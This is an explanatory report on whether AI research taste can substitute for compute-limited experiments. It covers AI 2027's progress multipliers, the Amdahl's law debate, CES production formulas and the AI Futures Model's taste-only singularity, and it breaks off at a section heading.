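# Testing whether AI research taste can substitute for running experiments

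## What research taste is and why experiments limit AI progress

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing the right lessons from their results. Many researchers call it judgment. In artificial intelligence, a researcher with good taste makes more progress with the same amount of computing power ("compute"). This matters because testing an idea usually means training a neural network, and every laboratory has a limited supply of compute for training.

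Forecasters care about research taste because AI systems are doing more and more of AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) works out the later stages of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems with superhuman judgment choose much better experiments than people do, and software improves many times faster on the same hardware. In slower forecasts, better judgment speeds up progress much less. Forecasters disagree partly about how well an AI system can predict which ideas will work before anyone runs the experiments, and this can be measured.

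Definitions of taste vary a little. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, defines it as the intuition and judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions, those with no obvious route to the right answer. It divides taste into strategic taste (picking a problem, noticing which odd result deserves a closer look) and tactical taste (designing an experiment that separates two hypotheses, reading an ambiguous result). Kokotajlo and Lifland define taste as "how fast you learn from experiments", so a researcher with ten times the taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources for the same progress. This definition leaves open whether any human or machine could be ten times better.

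### The research loop

Suppose a researcher notices that some layers of a language model change erratically early in training while others barely change, and wonders whether each layer should have its own step size. This would be a change to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's internal numbers (its weights) after each batch of training data. The team has perhaps thirty other ideas, such as a new filter for the training data, but only enough compute to test a few, so it has to rank them.

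If the team chooses the new optimizer, someone codes it and does a tiny run, a few minutes long, to find bugs. The team then runs a small-scale test. It trains two modest models that are identical except that one uses the old optimizer and the other uses the new one, and compares how well they predict text they have not seen.

Suppose the new optimizer reaches the old one's score with 8% less compute. Separate step sizes may be the reason, but the researcher may also have tuned the new optimizer's settings more carefully than the old one's, or the random starting weights may have been lucky. Another run with a properly tuned baseline would help distinguish these explanations, but it would use more compute. If the gain survives, the team repeats the test on a model ten times larger, and perhaps on an even larger one, because a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. The change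 goes into the main training run, which produces the model the company releases, only after it passes these tests.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at a laboratory in which each team does about one small-scale run a week, with miniature runs in between for debugging, and the ideas that survive get larger tests. They add that the process is really fractal, with smaller loops of drafting, running and fixing code inside the big loop.

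They divide the work into two kinds. **Experiment selection** is thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results, such as preferring the optimizer to the data filter or suspecting the badly tuned baseline. **Experiment implementation** is coding, running and monitoring a chosen experiment, such as writing the optimizer and watching the run for crashes. The boundary is blurry in places. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of over sixty research tasks from a group that studies trends in AI, uses six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It breaks the tasks that need some taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, into especially small pieces because people disagree about them.

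Kokotajlo and Lifland expected implementation to be automated sooner because code is plentiful as training data and easy to check. So far that looks right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Better agents may not explain the whole rise, since researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

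Choosing what to pursue has shifted less to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of the company's agents. That small fraction is only weak evidence that the agents have little influence on planning, because such choices take few words to state. The November interviews are more informative. In them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

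### Why cheap coding leaves experiments scarce

Suppose a project takes ten days: four of coding, four of waiting for runs to finish, and two of discussing the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume roughly a hundredfold speedup in coding from an AI that codes better than the best engineer and runs as many copies. That speedup would cut the four days of coding to about an hour, but the project would still take about six days, making it about 1.7 times faster overall.

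A whole laboratory can gain even less from faster coding because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, its processors run one team's experiment while another team writes code. If the laboratory has enough **experiment compute** (the computing power it can spend on test runs, as opposed to main training runs or serving users) for twenty small runs a week, and already uses all of it, then writing code faster only makes the queue longer. Coding agents can still help the laboratory get more out of the same compute by catching a bug before it ruins a run, stopping a hopeless run early, or finding a smaller version of the experiment that answers the same question. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect these steps to save a meaningful amount of compute, but nothing close to a hundredfold.

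Experiments take up more compute than the popular picture suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which most of the compute goes to the big training run and the teams divide what is left. However, the remaining 77% to 90% covers making synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release, as well as experiments. The percentages are also shares of money rather than calculations, which matters because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more failed jobs and idle gaps.

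Compute can limit research even at labs with large budgets. This is partly because the last step of the loop is testing whether an algorithm keeps working at larger scale, which Epoch AI notes takes a lot of compute. OpenAI, which spends more than almost anyone, calls compute a "gating factor" in its September account and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record there in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so coding agents don't explain all of the increase.

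The same account reports that in August 2026 OpenAI imposed security restrictions on work with its Astra models, and within a week the number of processors allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other models' work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had a backlog of work to run. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer, EconoTimes reports, was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. They would give up a larger share of headcount than of compute, which is consistent with compute being the scarcer of the two.

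There is evidence, however, that any shortage of experiments has not yet stopped AI progress from accelerating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The strength of this evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

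### What "substitute" can mean

If experiments are the scarce input, better judgment could stand in for them in several ways, which people often run together.

The most direct way to substitute prediction for experiments is to skip a run. If a model predicts that separate step sizes will gain nothing and the team believes it, nobody does the experiment, which saves all the compute and time it would have taken. This use also requires the most reliable predictions. When the prediction is wrong, the team loses a real improvement and never finds out, because there is no result to correct the mistake.

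**Choosing better runs from the same budget.** Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and enough compute to test 20. Picking at random, it would find 2 of the good ones on average. If better judgment lets it include 5 of them, it makes two and a half times as many discoveries with the same compute. The predictor can be wrong about most individual ideas and still be useful, as long as its picks work more often than random ones.

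**Research taste can help researchers learn more from each run.** For example, including the well-tuned baseline in the optimizer test from the start settles in one round of training a question that would otherwise take two. Researchers can also spot a clue in a failed run that leads to a better idea. Neither requires predicting which idea will work best.

Researchers have mostly tested language models' taste by measuring the abilities behind skipping and choosing. They show a model two or more ideas whose results are already on record and ask which did better, or by how much. They can then check its answers against those results. Grading a lesson drawn from an experiment is much harder, because someone has to know what the right lesson was. The existing tests also usually give the model the ideas. Thinking of the optimizer in the first place is part of selection too, and a good score at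 ranking other people's ideas is only indirect evidence of that ability.

### How researchers score predictions

The simplest score is **pairwise accuracy**, the share of pairs in which the predictor names the idea that did better. A model that picks the winner in seven of ten pairs scores 70%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. The score ignores how much better the winner did, so missing a breakthrough counts the same as misjudging two ideas that were practically tied. Scores will also be higher on a test made of pairs with large differences than on one made of close calls. Usually "better" refers to a measured result, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between AI safety proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers, so a high score there means agreeing with experts, who may be wrong.

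**Correlation with outcomes** measures how closely the sizes of predicted gains track the sizes of measured ones. It ranges from 1 for a perfect straight-line relation to 0 for no such relation, and is negative when larger predicted gains tend to go with smaller measured ones. If a model predicts that three changes will improve a score by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the measured improvements are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction was half the measured value. A high correlation therefore helps a team decide what to try first, but it does not guarantee that the predicted numbers are right, which matters more when the team is thinking of skipping the run.

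**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, applies the same measure to the order of the ideas. Suppose the predicted gains for four ideas are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the measured ones are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The order is exactly right, so the rank correlation is 1, while the ordinary correlation drops to 0.89 because the model badly underestimated the best idea. When there are no ties, the formula is

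ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of ideas and d is the difference between an idea's predicted and actual rank. If the predictor gets four ideas in the right order except that it swaps the top two, the differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same four ideas make six pairs, of which the predictor has got five right, so its pairwise accuracy is 83%. Both scores look good. But a team with compute for a single run would have picked the wrong idea.

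All of these scores mean little if the answers were in the model's training text. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, including research papers, so a model that "predicts" a published result may have memorized it. The test therefore has to take into account the model's **knowledge cut-off**, the date after which it has seen no training text. A model with a cut-off of June 2025 may have memorized a paper published that March, but it can't have seen results that first appeared in September unless it can look them up. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, 40 from before the cut-off and 60 from after, and the model gets 90% of the earlier pairs right and 60% of the later ones. Its overall accuracy is 72%, but only the 60% on the later pairs bears on research taste.

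## How AI 2027 turns better judgment into faster progress

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland published their takeoff forecast alongside AI 2027. It explains how the scenario goes in about a year from an AI that does all of a company's coding to one that beats people at every cognitive task. They assume the company gets no extra computing power in that time, so all of the acceleration has to come from better software. In the later stages, most of it comes from research taste.

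They measure the acceleration with a **progress multiplier**, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. If researchers with AI achieve in one week what people alone would achieve in five, the multiplier is 5. Each of the four milestones has its own multiplier:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
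|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Everything the best AI researcher does, including choosing experiments, 30 times faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level above the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best | 250 | 95 years |
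| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | |

The gap between researchers is a ratio. If the best researcher at the company were three times as good as the median one, a superintelligent AI researcher would be 3 × 3 = 9 times as good as the best.

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert these numbers into dates by dividing the human-only time by the multiplier, which rises gradually between milestones. The 19 years of human-only work after the superhuman AI researcher then take under four months, and the next 95 years take about two months. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The interval is wide partly because the human-only times are also rough guesses.

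If the multiplier stayed at 25 instead of rising further, the last two steps would take about four and a half years (114 ÷ 25) rather than less than six months.

### How the forecast reaches 5 and 25

People still mostly choose the experiments when they have a superhuman coder, so its multiplier of 5 comes from getting more out of the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if a company today gave one team all of its processors instead of a fifth of them, the team would go only about 1.5 times faster, because the processors would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team might go almost five times faster, so the company could put all of its compute behind whichever project mattered most.

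AI 2027's guess is that this flexibility speeds up research 1.5 to 3 times. It multiplies that by 1.2 to 2 for smaller experiments, by 1.2 to 2 again for less waste, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. It also multiplies by 0.8 to 1 because copies of one AI may share blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and AI 2027 settles on 5.

AI 2027 estimates the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in three ways. The first extends the earlier list of factors and adds two for taste: 2 to 8 for having far more minds think about each choice, and 1.5 to 5 for having better minds. In the middle of their ranges, these two factors multiply to about 11. The whole list multiplies to 417, which AI 2027 sets aside because it seemed too high. It acknowledges that the earlier estimate of 5 may also be too high, since it came from the same kind of list.

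Kokotajlo and Lifland's second estimate starts from a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster, which leaves each with a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of work. They assume that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would progress at 40% of their usual pace. They extrapolate this to 22% for a thirtieth, so the company makes progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22), though their formula gives 26%, for a factor of nearly 8. They chose the 40% by judgment. In an informal poll, a handful of AI safety researchers had given a median of 60%, which would have made the factor about 14, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that work at leading AI companies depends more on compute.

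AI 2027 then multiplies the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and by between 0.25 and 0.95 for the loss of diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

The third estimate uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each person, thinking 30 times as fast. The five expected AI progress to speed up by 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average because they think only about half of current progress comes from software. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for researcher quality and got 24.

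AI 2027 describes the close agreement between the second and third methods as surprising, and uses 25 as its estimate. However, both methods include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a single small survey. Without it, each estimate would be about 10, so the agreement is some evidence for the 10 but none for the 2.5.

The interviews do support discarding the 417. The same five people also estimated the gains from separate sources, such as better debugging and prioritization. Multiplied together, those gains came to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. One likely reason is that the savings overlap, since a team can't save compute by shrinking an experiment it has already decided to skip.

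### How taste lifts 25 to 250

The multipliers above 25 come from the same survey as the 2.5. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone there were as good as the best person than if everyone were as good as the median employee. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, it was 3.25 times.

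A real company already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that raising everyone to the top level would bring only half of the full 6.25-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. This gives a gain of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

Beyond the superhuman AI researcher, AI 2027 uses only the 3.25 multiplier, because engineering no longer limits research by then. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two more of these steps above the best human, and 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10.6. AI 2027 rounds this to 10, which gives 25 × 10 = 250. Reaching superintelligence takes another 1.25 jumps of that size, which would multiply progress by about 18 (10 to the power of 1.25). AI 2027 lowers this to 8 for expected diminishing returns, which gives 250 × 8 = 2,000.

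Kokotajlo and Lifland support this arithmetic with two premises. First, people differ a lot in how well they choose experiments, even within a leading company. Second, an AI could improve on the best human by much more than that, and one at the limits of intelligence would gain at least a factor of 1,000 from experiment selection alone. The multipliers in the table require a factor of only about 80 (2,000 ÷ 25), so the estimate of 1,000 could be much too high without changing them.

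AI 2027 argues that if an AI's research taste lets it select experiments that are N times more valuable, the progress multiplier rises by a factor of N, whatever happens to the rest of the research process. Suppose a laboratory runs twenty small experiments a week and uses what it learns to make its training 1% more efficient. If the experiments were five times as valuable, the same twenty runs would make training 5% more efficient.

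Put this way, the claim almost follows from Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of taste as how fast one learns from experiments. *TastyBench* likewise describes taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier", citing AI 2027. The main disagreement is about how large N can get.

Choosing well from a fixed list can't raise N very much. For the team that can test 20 of its 100 ideas, perfect choice finds all ten good ones, while random choice finds two on average. That fivefold gain is the maximum, however intelligent the AI is. To go further, the AI has to think of better ideas or learn more from each run.

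In *When Decades Become Days*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman works through what a very large research speedup might require. In his example, research would go 2,500 times faster (10 × 5 × 2 × 25) if researchers chose experiments ten times better, learned five times more from each, avoided bugs that would have ruined half of them, and ran each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Newman thinks any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. Taste, which covers choosing experiments and learning from them, accounts for a factor of 50. Avoiding bugs and using less compute account for the other factor of 50.

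### How well the premises hold up

With only eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so asking one or two different friends could have moved it noticeably. Friends of forecasters who expect fast AI progress may also share their outlook. But these people had watched the best researchers at work, which few others have. Their median was also higher than the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed before seeing the answers. Lifland later mentioned a larger survey with similar results in the comments on Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but he had not published it and warned that it was done more quickly and might have confused some respondents about definitions.

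A bigger sample would not fix everything, because nobody has seen a company made up entirely of its best researchers, and respondents have to infer how it would perform from the success of individuals. Some of that success is luck. If hundreds of people each bet on a few uncertain ideas, some will have an impressive run of wins even if they all have the same taste. The best-known researchers may also get more compute and stronger colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high pay of top researchers as further evidence, but companies may be paying for engineering or leadership as well as taste.

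The exact size of the gap in taste matters because the forecast squares it. A gap of 2 would make the superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier 100 instead of 250, and a gap of 10 would make it 2,500. Both gaps are within the range of informed opinion. One commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* thought the median employee of an AI company was probably ten times worse at using compute than the best.

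Squaring the gap also assumes that taste keeps improving at the same rate beyond the best human, where there is no data. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the differences between people show no sign of levelling off near the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were at the limit. They speculate that a search of a thousand or a million Earths could find someone with ten times better taste than anyone today. They acknowledge that they have little evidence for this, and compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

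The best human researcher probably isn't exactly at the limit of research taste, but that limit depends on how predictable experiments are as well as on how clever the predictor is. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs, so in at least one skill it is possible to be far better than the top human. But a chess program can work out exactly what position follows from each move, while nobody can work out exactly how a training run will turn out without doing it or a smaller one like it. If much of the result depends on details that no one can foresee, even a superintelligence will have to run many experiments.

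Shared blind spots are a particular problem for taste. In the scenario, the company runs about 200,000 copies of its AI researcher. If the copies all wrongly believe that a certain kind of optimizer never works, having more of them doesn't help, because none of them will propose the experiment that would prove them wrong. A human laboratory is more likely to have someone stubborn enough to try it. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this with a diversity factor, which in the middle of its range halves the second estimate of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. But they call that factor a wild guess, and they don't apply a further penalty as the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, where progress depends most heavily on the AIs' own judgment.

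### The Amdahl's law objection

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster a process can go when only parts of it speed up. If a share s of the work stays as slow as before, the whole process can go at most 1/s times faster. Some critics applied this to AI research. They argued that if gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can go at most ten times faster, which would rule out multipliers of 25 or 250.

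Kokotajlo and Lifland reply with an imaginary AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in coding or running them. Suppose implementation takes half of researchers' time and the AI's experiments are ten times as valuable. The laboratory then makes far more than twice the progress, even though each experiment takes as long to implement as before. This exceeds the twofold speedup that Amdahl's law would allow, because the law assumes a fixed amount of work and better taste reduces the work needed.

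Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that this is too simple, because AI research involves many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and brilliance at one doesn't make up for slowness in the others. Suppose there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI barely helps with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most about 100 times faster. A 2,000-fold speedup would require AI to accelerate practically every activity.

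Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the milestones, as defined, already rule this out. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people even at its weakest important skill, while working 30 times faster. If it is also 30 times faster at the ten awkward activities, the cap rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He added that an AI this broad might take longer to build than he had assumed, and that people would have to build it without the help of such an AI. He still wanted to know whether superhuman taste could get dramatically more out of each experiment.

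Greenblatt's answer deals with slow thinking and slow labor, but not with slow experiments. He said that any remaining case against huge speedups would have to rest on compute, and he suspected that the multipliers in AI 2027 were too high. He also suspected that the human-only times were too long, which would partly offset the high multipliers. The people Forethought interviewed also expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck.

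Better experiments save time on the steps that a laboratory repeats with each experiment, because it needs fewer experiments, but not on steps that take the same time however good the experiments are. The claim that they multiply progress "regardless of the rest" is therefore also too strong. Suppose a new model takes nine months of experiments followed by a three-month training run. If experiments become ten times as valuable, the nine months shrink to about one, but the training run still takes three, so the project goes only about three times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly avoid this problem because companies in their scenario mostly keep training existing models instead of starting from scratch.

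Some lessons also come only from using a system in the world. Second Thoughts cites Waymo, the self-driving car company, which rented a parking lot in San Francisco and found that its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night. Better taste in training experiments would probably not have revealed this problem.

Another argument for large speedups doesn't depend on breaking research into steps. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks the reader to imagine a laboratory with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. It argues that anyone who expects that laboratory to achieve much less should expect one with a huge number of very fast researchers to achieve much more. This makes it harder to insist that only compute matters. But adding researchers may help less than losing them hurts, because today's laboratories may already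 run the obviously good experiments that a much smaller staff would miss.

### How an AI could acquire such taste

Newman expected research taste to arrive well after coding skill, because choosing experiments is a more advanced ability. Lifland expected a smaller gap. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he pointed out that a months-long coding project also involves many vague decisions that nobody can check quickly, so an AI that can handle such a project has already learned some judgment.

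Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. They give a 55% chance that a company will have to build new training exercises for the missing skills, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem needing new methods. One exercise they propose is to have the AI predict the result of an experiment before it runs. Another is to ask an AI whose knowledge stops six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then.

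To train an AI on questions of research taste, a company needs ground truth, meaning correct answers to grade it against. AI 2027 acknowledges that these might be so hard to get that the approach would stall. But it is also hard to grade whether code faithfully captures what a scientist wanted, so AI 2027 suggests that whatever method produces a superhuman coder might work for research with some adjustment.

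Predictions about a single experiment are easier to grade, since anyone can run the experiment and check the result. But running it uses the compute that good taste is supposed to save. Another commenter on Newman's post suggested learning from existing research logs and interviews with researchers, which draw on experiments that have already been run. The same commenter thought an AI might instead learn more than people do from each result, or make up for weak taste by thinking for a very long time, but expected extra thinking to stop helping quickly.

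In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the April forecast with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and they still expect research taste to be the main driver of any fast takeoff. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the most important number behind such a takeoff is the rate at which AI systems gain taste as they become generally more capable, and that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the outcomes of experiments.

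## Later models and the limit set by computing power

Most forecasters since AI 2027 accept that a laboratory's computing power limits its research. They disagree about whether better research taste can compensate for that limit, and much of the disagreement comes from where they put taste in their formulas.

### Two places for taste in the formula

Let L be the labor that goes into research, C the experiment compute, and F(L, C) the rate of progress that the two produce together. Let T be research taste, with T = 1 for today's researchers. In the whole-process form, taste multiplies everything:

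progress = T × F(L, C).

In the labor-only form, taste multiplies the labor, which still needs compute to work with:

progress = F(T × L, C).

In the whole-process form, researchers with ten times the taste get ten times as much out of the same experiments. The labor-only form instead treats each of them as ten ordinary researchers, all sharing the same processors.

How much this matters depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Economists measure that with the **elasticity of substitution**, the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For example, if researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and the company responds by using 0.5% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a large increase in one achieves little without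 more of the other. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a fixed supply of compute.

A simple formula with an elasticity of 0.5 is

F = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C).

With L = C = 1, progress is 1. If taste becomes ten times better, progress rises to 10 in the whole-process form, but only to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, in the labor-only form. Perfect taste would shrink the labor term to zero, leaving 1/0.5 = 2, so in the labor-only form a superintelligence could at most double the rate of progress.

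The example belongs to a family of formulas with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how much faster research goes in the labor-only form, starting again from L = C = 1.

| Elasticity | ρ | Taste 10 times better | Taste 1,000 times better | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
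| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

When taste improves tenfold, the choice of elasticity makes little difference. The results range from 1.8 to 3.2, compared with 10 in the whole-process form. The choice becomes important when taste improves a thousandfold.

Which form fits better depends on the kind of judgment. An AI that picks better ideas makes more discoveries from the same number of runs, with no extra compute, which fits the whole-process form. An AI that thinks of ten times as many promising ideas but can't tell which are best still has to test them, which is closer to the labor-only form.

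### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, replaced its April forecast in December 2025 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses the whole-process form. In this model, coding labor and experiment compute together determine how fast a company can run experiments. They are mild complements, with a median elasticity of about 0.87. The modelers are very unsure about the maximum speedup from unlimited coding labor alone, and give a 90% range of 2 to 201. The model then multiplies the rate of experimentation by the company's research taste.

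Taste is a separate variable, and in people it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

The same rule applies beyond the human range. An AI three times as far above the median as that top researcher would have about 51 times the median taste (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7). AI systems gain a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for software improvements. A ceiling on taste slows this growth at very high levels.

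The evidence for the exponential rule comes from a survey of twelve people. Their answers implied that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. This supports the rule among human researchers, but only weakly because the sample is so small. The survey can't show whether the rule holds for an AI 9 standard deviations above the median, since no human is anywhere near that level.

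The gap of 3.7 is close to the 3.25 in AI 2027, but it is still a matter of opinion. High pay for top researchers is weaker evidence of a large gap than it looks. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that a slightly better researcher can earn far more when their work reaches a billion users and several lesser researchers can't replace them. Its example is a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they find the same two insights.

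In that example the superstar is only 1.5 times as good, which would mean a much slower takeoff than a ratio of 3.7. But the example also supports keeping taste out of the labor term, since extra labor can't make up the difference.

In the model, AI systems replace the researchers they outperform, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. This average rises slowly at first, because the AI systems displace only the weakest judges, then faster once the whole company relies on AI judgment. The average probably understates the influence of the few people who set a laboratory's direction, since their choices affect what everyone else works on.

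### The taste-only singularity

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Better taste leads to better software, better software produces AI systems with better taste, and each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the one before. This happens without any extra compute or improvement in coding.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against this loop. A taste-only singularity therefore requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

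To make this precise, let S be the efficiency of AI software. The model has S grow at a percentage rate proportional to

T × F(L, C) / S^β,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that labor and compute stay fixed and that taste rises in proportion to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

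With the modelers' median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19%, but the next doubling takes about 24% more research effort. Because taste improves slightly less than the required effort grows, each doubling of the progress multiplier takes 20% longer than the last. If one doubling took six months, the next two would take 7.2 and 8.6 months.

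In AI 2027, by contrast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the next two would take about 4.2 and 2.9 months, and an infinite series of doublings would take 20 months in total. This is why people speak of a singularity, although in reality the limits of intelligence would end the series.

The simulations vary widely around the median case. Taste improves fast enough for a taste-only singularity in 38% of them, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

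In the new model, AI systems can reach superintelligence even without a singularity because, unlike AI 2027, it lets the company's compute keep growing. But in some simulations the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and further progress has to wait for more chips.

### How the forecasts moved

The new model also forecasts a later arrival for the superhuman coder, in December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. One version of the earlier timelines model had forecast January 2027, almost five years sooner.

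The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to smaller speedups from AI systems that can't yet do all the coding. The earlier model had overlooked that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much these intermediate systems would help. Adding experiment compute as an input accounts for about another year, slower growth in compute and staff for one more, and revised parameters for the last. The forecast changed more because of better modeling than because of new evidence about AI.

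The predicted takeoff slowed for a different reason. The modelers conclude that most of the change must come from how quickly AI systems gain taste, because they had already estimated the gap between top and median researchers, and their new assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find is fairly favorable to fast progress. AI 2027 had never estimated the rate at which AI systems gain taste directly. The new estimate is based on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various other measures, so it is reliable only if taste improves like those other abilities.

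The one-year takeoff in AI 2027 was also only partly based on the takeoff forecast. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the forecast was finished fairly late, when changing the speed of the story would have taken a lot of work. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

Both forecasters expected a somewhat faster takeoff than their new model predicts. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland's own figures in December 2025 were 30% and 60%. His were higher partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. He also thought that a company with a vast supply of AI labor could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, so compute would limit its progress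 less.

Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer. But he trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would go than on when it would begin. The model neglects experiments that take a long time however much compute is available, and he wanted to examine these more closely. He also thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the parameters.

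The model's link between taste and effective compute could be disputed. If AI systems learn taste mainly from the results of experiments, a shortage of experiments would slow the growth of taste as well as its use.

### Counting better judgment as more workers

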